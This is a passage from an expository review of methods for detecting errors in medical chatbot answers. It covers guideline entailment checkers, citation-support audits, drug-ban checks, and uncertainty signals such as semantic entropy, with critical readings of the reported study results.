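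A search can also find the right chapter of a guideline but miss the passages the checker needs. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a hospital in Taiwan that estimates patients' risk of diabetes and writes reports citing the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards. The researchers tested its search with 50 questions. The top five results included the right chapter 94% of the time, but only 75% of the passages they had marked as correct. This was partly because a model that reorders the results favored long narrative passages, while the answer was often in a short recommendation or a table. Combining that model's ranking with the original one improved the results.

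### Does the passage imply the claim?

The checker reaches a verdict by testing for entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim has to be true whenever the passage is true. It contradicts the claim if they can't both be true. Otherwise, the passage leaves the claim unsettled.

Entailment works in only one direction, from a broader group of patients to a narrower one within it. A recommendation for all adults with high blood pressure implies the same advice for those over 60, unless the guideline makes an exception for them. But a recommendation for patients whose blood pressure resists treatment implies nothing about other patients with high blood pressure. A checker that ignores which patients a recommendation covers will accept claims that are much too broad.

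The strength of a recommendation is harder to check. "Doctors should do this" logically implies "doctors may do this", so an entailment test can accept advice that is weaker than the guideline's. The test also doesn't give a clear result for the renal denervation claim. A procedure that "may be reasonable" could also be one that patients should have, so a language-model judge could justify either "contradicted" or "impossible to settle". The contradiction is clear only if the checker treats the claim as a statement about the guideline's grade, because the guideline uses "should" for Class 1 recommendations and "may be reasonable" for Class 2b.

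No passage in the knowledge base addresses whether patients can stop a drug after renal denervation, so the last claim should stay unsettled. Some checkers can't leave a claim unsettled. MedScore's, for example, prompts a language model to answer "true" or "false" and counts any other reply as false. It would probably reject the claim about stopping a drug, which no passage contradicts, just as it would reject the claim with the wrong threshold.

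DIASENTINEL has the opposite problem, because its software treats a verdict of "uncertain" as a pass. Its entailment check uses the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B. Shueh and colleagues tested the check on 20 claims that the accompanying passage supported and 20 that they had altered so that the passage no longer supported them. It accepted all the supported claims, but also four of the altered ones. Three of those four had received "uncertain" verdicts, and the fourth shared some numbers with its passage. The model gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs, so running it again would not have exposed the mistakes.

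The same answer can get very different scores depending on how it is checked. Huang and colleagues found that MedScore's results varied significantly with the method of splitting answers into claims, the reference collection and the model that judged the claims. A score of "90% factual" therefore means little without those details.

### From separate verdicts to a decision

FActScore's formula gives the example answer 25%, because the knowledge base supports one of its four medical claims. If the splitter listed the supported claim (the team evaluation) twice, the score would rise to 40%. Averaging can also hide a dangerous error, because an answer with 20 correct statements about diet and one lethal dose would score 95%.

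Other systems require support for every claim before they approve an answer. This is safer, but it treats an unconfirmed remark about side effects as seriously as a wrong dose. A clinical service could instead give more weight to errors about doses, exclusions and procedures. In the example, the overstated advice would count for more than the wrong threshold because the advice could lead a patient to seek an invasive procedure. Someone with medical knowledge would have to set the weights, and the service would still have to decide whether to block the answer, rewrite it or add a warning.

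### Whether a citation exists and whether it supports the claim

An answer still needs checking when the chatbot cites its sources. Most chatbots will cite sources on request. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of AI-generated information about surgery, asked nine chatbots for references and got some from each. ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two versions of DeepSeek had given none until asked.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. A program can usually check that the source exists by opening the link. Checking whether it supports the claim requires an entailment test, and checking whether it suits the reader requires knowing about the patient and the source's quality.

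Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a system called SourceCheckup to measure the first two. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, the medical reference service UpToDate and Reddit. In January 2024 the researchers asked these questions to GPT-4 (with and without web search), Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every page cited in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if any of those pages supported it, even if the chatbot had attached the citation to a different sentence.

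Doctors checked parts of this process. One found that all 330 sampled statements came from the original answers and that GPT-4 had missed only six. Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another.

The models without web search gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. The Internet Archive had copies of very few of the broken links, which suggests the models had invented most of them. GPT-4 with web search solved this problem, but the pages it cited did not support about 30% of its statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

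The unsupported statements seem to have been concentrated in certain answers. Answers in the doctor's sample averaged about 4.6 statements. If each statement had independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only about one answer in five would have been fully supported (0.7 to the power of 4.6 is 0.19), but slightly over half were. A single unsupported statement is therefore a good reason to look more closely at the rest of the answer.

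*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, covered seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did about as well as GPT-4 had in the earlier version. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots, but any system can cite a working link that doesn't support its claim.

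Some newer tests still don't measure that gap. In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI systems write reference documents on tumors and scored each system for "factual consistency". A claim passes if at least one of its cited pages opens and a language model judges that the page covers the same topic or a closely related one. A claim that patients should have renal denervation would therefore pass if it cited the guideline's cautious passage on the procedure. Baichuan-M3-Plus, a medical model, scored 97% for factual consistency, though its documents contained only 28% of the claims in the expert versions.

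### Checks that need no model's judgment

Some comparisons don't need a language model at all. A fixed check is an ordinary program that applies a written rule and always returns the same result for the same input. DIASENTINEL runs four of them on each report before a doctor sees it:

- **Risk:** the risk score and category in the report match those the system calculated.
- **Values:** the laboratory results and other measurements match the patient's record.
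- **Trends:** a statement such as "fasting glucose is rising" matches the change the system calculated from the past year's results.
- **Citations:** the sources in the report match the guideline passages the system retrieved.

The entailment check runs alongside the four fixed checks because a citation can point to the right page and still not support the recommendation. Shueh and colleagues tested each fixed check on three reports with a planted error and three without. The checks caught all 12 errors and raised no false alarms. One would expect roughly this result from a program that compares two stored values, and the researchers say the test doesn't establish reliability in clinical use.

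Fixed checks can also pass inaccurate statements. The risk check, for example, confirms that the report has copied the system's estimate correctly, but the estimate may be poor. At the risk model's default cut-off, only 16% of the patients it flagged developed diabetes within a year.

Rules work best when both sides of a comparison have an exact form, such as a number with its unit, a date, a drug name, a grade or a quotation. They can handle units more reliably than a language model. For example, the diabetes threshold of 126 mg/dL is written as 7.0 mmol/L in some countries. A program can divide 126 by 18 to confirm that the two values match, but a language model that overlooks the units might flag a correct claim.

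Even when a rule compares numbers, it has to check what each number refers to. A rule that only searches the guideline for "140/90" will accept the wrong threshold in the example, because the guideline lists 140/90 as the start of stage 2. The rule needs a record that links "high blood pressure starts at" to 130/80, and a language model will probably have to recognize that the chatbot's sentence is about where high blood pressure starts.

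A rule for the strength of advice could treat "should" as Class 1 and "may be reasonable" as Class 2b. It would flag the advice on renal denervation but miss "I'd have the procedure if I were you", which is just as strong without containing any of the listed words.

Checking quotations has a similar limit. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of requiring a language model to support its decisions about biomedical texts with word-for-word quotes that a program can verify. A chatbot could still accurately quote the passage saying that renal denervation "may be reasonable" and then tell the patient to have the procedure, much as ClinicBot quoted the right glucose range but misclassified the patient.

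### Auditing drug advice against bans

Drug bans seem ideal for a fixed check, since a regulator has either withdrawn a drug or not. They also change after a model's training ends. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions. The once-correct answer to each is a drug that regulators have since banned, withdrawn or given a serious warning. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because of its risks to the heart and blood vessels.

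One system uses a single language model in several roles. The model first answers the question as a clinician, then extracts the drug and the condition from its answer. The software searches the web for bans and safety alerts, and the model, now acting as an auditor, reads the results and labels the drug safe or unsafe. If the drug is labeled unsafe, the model returns to the clinician role and must choose another option or say that none is safe, with up to three retries.

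In what Osama and colleagues call deterministic verification, the retry rule is fixed, but the label can vary because it depends on which pages the search returns and how the model interprets them.

The tests covered five open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B and 20B, Llama 3 70B and 8B, and Falcon 3 7B. The audit reduced the share of answers counted as hallucinations from 90–99% to 36–41%, and the share that named the drug in question from 77–97% to 26–34%. The hallucination measure seems to include other wrong choices too, because without the audit GPT-OSS-120B chose that drug only 77% of the time but had an error rate of 94%.

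The audit probably explains only part of the improvement, because the prompts also differed. The prompt for the models without the audit required them to finish by naming the correct option, while the prompt for the audited system allowed it to say that no option was safe. The test also had no questions with a safe correct answer, so a system that refused every question would have made no errors. As a result, the test can't measure how often the audit blocks appropriate drugs. This matters because doctors still prescribe many drugs that carry serious warnings.

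Some errors remain even when the rule is clear. Depending on the model, between 14% and 26% of calls to the system's components failed to produce a usable output. Web search alone doesn't solve the problem either. Osama and colleagues tried a few questions on commercial chatbots that could browse the web. In one case, ChatGPT-5.3 found that a drug had been withdrawn and chose it anyway.

A true fixed check would convert brand names to ingredients, so that "Vioxx" becomes "rofecoxib", and look them up in a table of regulators' decisions. It would catch every drug in the table whose name it recognized, whatever the chatbot's reasoning. The table would also have to record how patients take each drug and in which country. For example, bromfenac, which Gemini 3.1 Pro chose in the same trial, was withdrawn as an oral painkiller, but doctors still prescribe it as eye drops, and a check based on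 names alone would flag both. The check would also miss a permitted drug that is dangerous for a particular patient, unless someone had written a rule for that combination and the system knew enough about the patient to apply it.

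## Can signs of uncertainty expose an answer that is confident and wrong?

A guideline checker can't confirm or refute a claim that its knowledge base doesn't cover, such as the advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide. Other methods don't need a guideline, because they look for signs that the model was guessing. A system can ask the model how sure it is, read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, repeat the question and compare the answers, or train a classifier on the model's internal activations. These methods catch many guesses but are much weaker against confident errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives consistently and with high probability.

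### Guesses and learned falsehoods

DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday were guesses. The model had little information about the birthday, so it spread its probability over many dates. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such arbitrary errors confabulations. Its medical example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. When asked the same question again, a model sometimes names the right gene mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one.

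A falsehood learned from training text may show no signs of uncertainty. Suppose most of a model's training text puts the start of high blood pressure at 140/90, while the 2025 US guideline puts it at 130/80. The model might then give "140/90" a probability of 97%. Ten attempts would all produce that answer about 74% of the time (0.97 to the power of 10), with no sign of doubt. The probability is high because the answer matches the training text, even though that text is out of date.

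Nobody has established how many confident errors arise this way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes, but they tested neither.

### Asking the model how sure it is

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in mid-2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to choose an option and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The typical rating was between 90 and 100 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%.

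Researchers often score signs of uncertainty by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored about 0.5 for the weakest model and 0.7 for the best, GPT-4o.

Some newer models do better. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, put 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models and counted the wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%. The last column follows from their figures for four of the models:

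| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with high stated confidence | Share of wrong answers with high stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 17.2% | 3.4% | 20% |
| **GPT-4o** | 21.6% | 18.0% | 83% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 29.4% | 24.8% | 84% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 50.2% | 49.8% | 99% |

In another test, the researchers replaced the right option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong options 81% of the time, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, a sign of some uncertainty. The test is slightly unfair because many of the questions presumably still contained enough information and lacked only the right option.

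### Token probabilities

In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, the probability of the chosen letter was a better signal than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o. A system that flagged every answer below the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones would catch 87% of GPT-4o's errors and miss 13%. It would also flag 21% of the right answers, and because right answers were far more common, only about a third of the flagged answers would be wrong. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so the cut-off would probably work somewhat less well on new ones.

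The same probability can also mean different things in different models. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 90% of the answers given a probability of 90% are right. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested 16 small open-weight models. On 100 US licensing questions, Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 90% confidence and 40% accuracy, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62% confidence and 66% accuracy. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), larger models answered questions about medical images more accurately but were still overconfident.

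Recent products also differ in how often their confident answers are wrong. In October 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models, which choose among given options and return a probability for each, on 1,273 US medical licensing questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, Jev got 15 of 877 wrong (1.7%) and Solar Decide Flash got 96 of 752 wrong (12.8%).

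A good result on one exam may not carry over to other questions. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) used a separate confidence score that Jev returns. Answers with a score of at least 0.9 were wrong 6%, 11% and 22% of the time on three benchmarks.

Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, where one token can represent the whole answer. But a chatbot can word the same advice in many ways, which splits the probability among them and can make a correct answer look doubtful. Some companies also withhold the probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't obtain them for GPT-5.

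### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' method measures how much the meaning of the answers varies, whatever their wording. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, p is simply the share of answers in a group, so the system doesn't need token probabilities.

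Suppose a system asks ten times where high blood pressure starts under the 2025 US guideline. Five answers say 130/80, three say 140/90 and two say 135/85. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

The maximum entropy for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all differ. If all ten are 140/90, there is one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0, so the score does not reveal the confident error.

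Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using now-obsolete models such as Llama 2. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Some false alarms came from the grouping step. In one case, it separated answers that gave an exact date from one that gave only the year, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

Long answers take more work to check because the system has to split them into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. With two questions per claim and three samples per question, an answer containing ten claims would need 60 extra samples.

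*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. A gate that passed every low-entropy answer would pass the ten identical wrong answers about blood pressure.

Tan and colleagues measured this weakness on science and trivia questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They then tested whether each method could distinguish right answers from self-consistent errors, and separately from errors that varied. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1-8B on science questions were:

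| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| **Token probability** | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| **Asking the model whether its answer is true** | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| **Classifier on the model's internal states** | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| **The same classifier plus one on a second model** | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, because those errors hardly vary while some right answers do. The problem may grow as models improve. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

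Repeating a question cannot expose a wrong answer if the system has no randomness. In Freyer and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Luna Decisions returned the same answers and probabilities in three runs, including 137 wrong answers. Its probabilities were more informative, since it gave only 26 of those wrong answers a probability of at least 90%.

### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Many current chatbots work through a problem in writing before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects errors by running two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off. The tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, with eight answers per question. If a question has n wrong answers, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

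C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

For example, if three of four wrong answers are 140/90 and one is 135/85, C is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) ÷ (4 × 3) = 0.5. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. The smaller model's average rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions they answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Users therefore see fewer errors, but repeating the question is less likely to expose the ones that remain. Token probability can also become misleading. In the smaller model, a higher probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

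Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is less certain because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

### Classifiers that read internal states

Each layer of a language model represents every token it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers can collect these lists for answers they know to be right or wrong and train a small classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling, and others that predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

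Such a classifier outperformed the other single-model methods in Tan and colleagues' test, but its performance depends on its training examples. When they trained it on trivia instead of science, its AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors on the science questions fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

Adding a second model helped because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap could be larger for outdated medical advice, which appears in papers and websites that many developers train models on. A hospital usually can't apply this method directly to a closed commercial model, because the company doesn't give access to the model's internal states.

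### How CHECK combines a database with a classifier

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, a system that compares answers with a database and looks for signs of uncertainty. The database contains clinical trial summaries that a Llama model wrote from records on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

A language-model judge answers two yes-or-no questions about each statement. The factual question is whether the database supports the statement, and the counterfactual question is whether the database contradicts it. The two replies determine the label:

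| Database supports it? | Database contradicts it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact |
| No | Yes | Hallucination |
| Yes | Yes | Judgment error |
| No | No | Coverage gap |

The counterfactual question lets CHECK separate a false statement from one that the database doesn't cover. It can also expose inconsistencies. For instance, one summary describes a trial with 11 patients but reports responses to treatment for only nine, so the judge might find evidence both for and against the claim that the trial had nine participants.

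CHECK's classifier doesn't use the database. Five open-weight models read the finished answer, and each computes the probability it would have given to every token. The classifier then looks at how uncertain each model was and how much the models differed. For two models with next-token probabilities P and Q, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P ÷ Q)

If both models give "130" a probability of 90% and "140" a probability of 10%, the divergence is 0. If the second model instead gives each token 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. The researchers expect models to agree on facts but differ on invented claims. However, three of the five models are versions of Llama and a fourth, Nemotron-70B, is derived from Llama, so they may well share errors.

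CHECK combines the two results as follows:

| Database label | Classifier | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Accept the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Flag the answer |
| Hallucination | Fact | Ask a person to review a possible learned falsehood |
| Fact | Hallucination | Ask a person to review a possible error of logic |
| Coverage gap | Either | Use the classifier's verdict and ask a person to confirm it |

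The rules don't mention judgment errors specifically, but CHECK sends unresolved cases to experts. The bromide claim would probably count as a coverage gap, so the classifier's verdict would stand until someone reviewed it.

When the database contradicts a statement that the classifier accepts, this suggests that the models learned the error in training. If all five models had learned the old blood pressure threshold, they would all give "140/90" a high probability, and the classifier would treat this agreement as a sign that the answer is true. A database with the current guideline would still contradict it. If the chatbot had only been guessing, the classifier would probably have flagged the answer too. A chatbot that learned an error in training is likely to repeat it to other users.

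Other explanations include an outdated database or a mistake by the judge. The classifier also caught only 66% of ordinary hallucinations in its main test, so about a third would end up in the same category as learned falsehoods. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues don't report a test of this rule. A simple test would be to give CHECK advice known to be outdated, such as keeping peanut from high-risk infants until age 3, and count how often it flags it for review.

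### Where CHECK's headline results come from

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that CHECK reduced the hallucination rate of Llama 3.3-70B from 31% to 0.3%. To get these figures, they had Llama answer 15 questions about each of 100 trials, using three different inputs:

| Input | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Title of the trial** | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
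| **Full registry record** | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| **Curated summary** | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The fall from 31% to 0.3% came from better input, not from detection, because CHECK didn't remove or correct any answers between the two conditions. Llama could copy details such as the number of patients and the side effects from a summary, but had to guess them when it had only a title.

The comparison also favors the summaries because the judge used them as its database. If a summary contained an error and Llama repeated it, the judge would label the answer a fact. One text generated for the project calls a trial "successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of an experimental cancer treatment for children, although it had 11 patients and no comparison group. A judge that relied on this text would accept the same conclusion from a chatbot.

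Llama 3.3-70B was also the judge, so it could overlook its own mistakes. Three scientists reviewed a sample of its verdicts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 has similar problems. The researchers trained and tested it on answers written from titles and from summaries, using the Llama judge's labels. If they used all the answers labeled as facts or hallucinations, the percentages above imply that 99% of the hallucinations came from titles and 72% of the facts came from summaries. A classifier that detected only whether Llama had received a title or a summary would then have an AUROC of about 0.85.

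The classifier did worse on single claims, which guideline checkers usually examine. Its AUROC was 0.90 for claims about trials and 0.76 for claims about a range of disorders. The false versions of the claims about disorders were written deliberately, using GPT-4o.

An experiment on the US licensing exam gives better evidence that the classifier is useful. GPT-4o got more than 96% of the questions right among the 30% that the classifier rated safest, and between 70% and 87% among the 40% it rated riskiest. The researchers then had GPT-4o answer the riskiest 40% twelve times each and took the most common answer. This raised its overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%, a gain of about 15 correct answers out of 1,273. They didn't report what happened when they did the same for a random 40% of the questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the classifier's ranking.

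## How many real errors do guideline checkers catch?

Many tests of checkers use false statements that researchers wrote on purpose. Two studies instead had people audit a guideline checker's verdicts on a chatbot's own errors. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), a cancer checker caught about half of the wrong claims in answers to questions that its developers had not used for tuning. The cardiology checker that Masimov and colleagues studied probably caught about 40%, though the true figure could be much lower or higher.

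### Cancer questions checked by GPT-4o

In Vladika and colleagues' system, GPT-4o carries out five steps:

1. It answers the question with the help of seven retrieved guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into claims, typically about seven.
3. It labels each claim true or false, using seven newly retrieved passages per claim.
4. It rewrites the claims it labeled false and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
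5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected claims.

The checker also treats the question as evidence, so it doesn't reject a statement about a patient's age just because no guideline mentions that patient. It has no label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

The researchers tested the system on four sets of questions. One set came from a tumor board, a meeting where specialists from several fields decide how to treat real cancer patients.

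| | Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | New cancer questions | Tumor board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| **Claims** | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| **Sensitivity** | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| **Precision** | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| **Hallucinations detected** | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| **Inaccuracies detected** | 58% | 50% | 27% | 50% |

The first column is the least informative because the researchers refined their prompts on those questions. For example, showing GPT-4o four worked examples instead of none raised sensitivity from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. The researchers accepted this trade because they considered missed errors worse than false alarms. On the other three sets, sensitivity was close to 50%. The perfect precision on the new cancer questions is based on very few flags, since 53 of the 60 answers had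 none.

The audits also varied in quality. One scientist with medical training rated the tuning questions and the tumor board cases. Four physicians rated the new cancer questions by majority vote, with a fifth to break ties. All four agreed in 85% of cases, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.16 (1 would be perfect). Kappa is low when nearly all verdicts are correct, as Vladika and colleagues explain, but the low value also means the physicians often disagreed about which verdicts were wrong. Because they graded the checker's verdicts instead of judging each claim from scratch, they may have overlooked some errors that the checker had accepted.

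### Why sensitivity is higher than hallucination detection

Sensitivity in this study covers every kind of wrong claim. The raters sorted errors into hallucinations, incorrect information, missing information and lack of context, and the two detection figures cover only hallucinations and incorrect information. The percentages for the tumor board cases fit the following counts:

| Type of error | Wrong claims | Flagged | Share flagged |
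|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| **Incorrect information** | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| **Missing information or context** | 44 | 26 | 59% |
| **All errors** | 74 | 34 | 46% |

The checker was much better at catching claims that left something out than claims that were false. It flagged only 8 of the 30 false ones. These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, on the assumption that every error belongs to exactly one type.

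Some of the percentages are based on only a few cases. The 25% detection rate means that one hallucination out of four was caught. For the new cancer questions, 38% means three out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%.

### Conflicting figures and the source of the "80%"

The journal version gives the detection rate for inaccuracies in tumor board cases as 24% in the text but 27% in the table. The preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), had more discrepancies. It gave the balanced accuracy for these cases, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as 78% in the text and 91% in the table. The preprint's sensitivity of 44% and specificity of 100% average 72%, the figure in the journal version. The journal version also lowers precision on these cases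 from 97% to 85%.

The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% mentioned in the abstract and discussion comes from a comparison of six open-weight models on the tuning questions. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, flagged 80% of the hallucinations in its own answers, and the other five flagged between 50% and 71%. GPT-4o never reached 80%. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on the other three question sets, where GPT-4o did much worse than on the tuning questions.

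The corrections still improved half of the tumor board answers, though they made 7.5% worse. A checker can improve that many answers while missing most errors, because the answers averaged almost two wrong claims each and fixing one improves the answer. On the new cancer questions, the corrections improved 10% of answers and made none worse.

It isn't clear that such gains required the guideline check. Vladika and colleagues compared their system with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. GPT-4o graded the answers on a benchmark with 1,337 criteria based on medical guidelines. Checking claims raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while Self-Refine raised it to 28.3. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, checking claims scored 24.6 and Self-Refine scored 21.0. Self-Refine may have done better with GPT-4o because the criteria reward advice that an answer might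 otherwise omit, and checking existing claims adds little new advice. Checking and rewriting an answer used about ten times as many tokens as writing it.

### Half of the cardiology flags were wrong

Masimov and colleagues went further in their audit, examining every flag and a sample of the claims their checker had accepted. Their 160 questions cover four European guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. An internist reviewed all the questions, 100 of which describe patients from published case reports and 60 of which ask for facts such as thresholds. The researchers checked every table and figure in the 627-record knowledge base against the original PDF, so faulty extraction should account for few wrong verdicts.

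GPT-5.4 answered from memory, whereas GPT-4o in the cancer study had already seen guideline passages when it wrote. GPT-4.1-mini then checked the claims under four retrieval settings, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times. This produced 1,920 checked answers and 606 flags before any correction. The audit sorted the flags into four classes:

| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
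|---|---|---|
| **Real error:** the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| **Checker's mistake:** the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| **Other source:** another source supports the claim and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| **Other version:** the claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A study that trusted the checker would therefore have reported about twice as many errors as it really found. A hospital that wants answers to match the current edition would also count flags on claims that follow an old edition as correct, and precision would then be 53%. However, many flags concern the same claim in different runs or settings. If each distinct claim counts once, 59 of 160 (37%) were real errors.

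The audit may also have underestimated the checker's precision. The internist confirmed the labels of the real errors but didn't review all the flags that the other auditors had labeled as checker mistakes. When GPT-5.4 judged those 235 flags again, it agreed with the checker on 113. If the auditors were wrong about all 113, precision would be about 66%.

Most of the 59 distinct errors were near misses:

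- **Numbers:** 25 had a wrong threshold, dose or limit.
- **Strength or direction:** 14 misstated the advice, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended".
- **Grades:** 8 gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence.
- **Population:** 6 applied a recommendation to too many or too few patients.
- **False attribution:** 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

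More than a third of the errors the checker caught (22 of 59) concerned the strength, direction or grading of advice, which an ordinary entailment test handles poorly. Advice of the wrong strength could be even more common among the errors it missed.

### Smaller passages, filters and repeated runs

The four retrieval settings differed in the size of the stored passages and in whether a filter limited the search:

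| Setting | Flags | Real errors | Precision | Distinct errors caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole tables** | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| **Single recommendations** | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| **Single recommendations, right guideline only** | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| **Single recommendations, right guideline and section only** | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Masimov and colleagues conclude that small passages with filters work best. The evidence for this is weak, because with about 150 flags per setting, a difference of six points in precision could easily be due to chance. The test also favoured the filters, because the researchers had written each question from a known section of a guideline and the filter used that section. A public chatbot would have to work out the right section from the question, as ClinicBot does, and would sometimes choose wrongly.

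Agreement between the settings was a more useful signal. When all four settings flagged a claim, it was a real error 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did.

Repeating the experiment also increased the number of errors found. A single run found between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the setting, while three runs combined found 71% to 80%. The researchers recommend running a checker three times where missed errors matter. However, GPT-5.4 apparently wrote new answers for each run, so an error found in only one run may have been absent from the other two answers. A fairer test would check the same answer three times. The 59 errors also exclude any that the checker missed every time, so all these percentages overestimate its sensitivity.

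### Estimating the errors that the checker accepted

To find out what the checker had missed, the internist reviewed 100 claims that it had accepted, without seeing the verdicts. The researchers drew them from a sample of 300 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had already judged again. GPT-5.4 had disputed 11 of the 300, and the internist reviewed all of those, along with 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 were wrong, and so were two of the 89. Weighting the groups by their size gives the share of accepted claims that were wrong:

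(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) ≈ 3.2%

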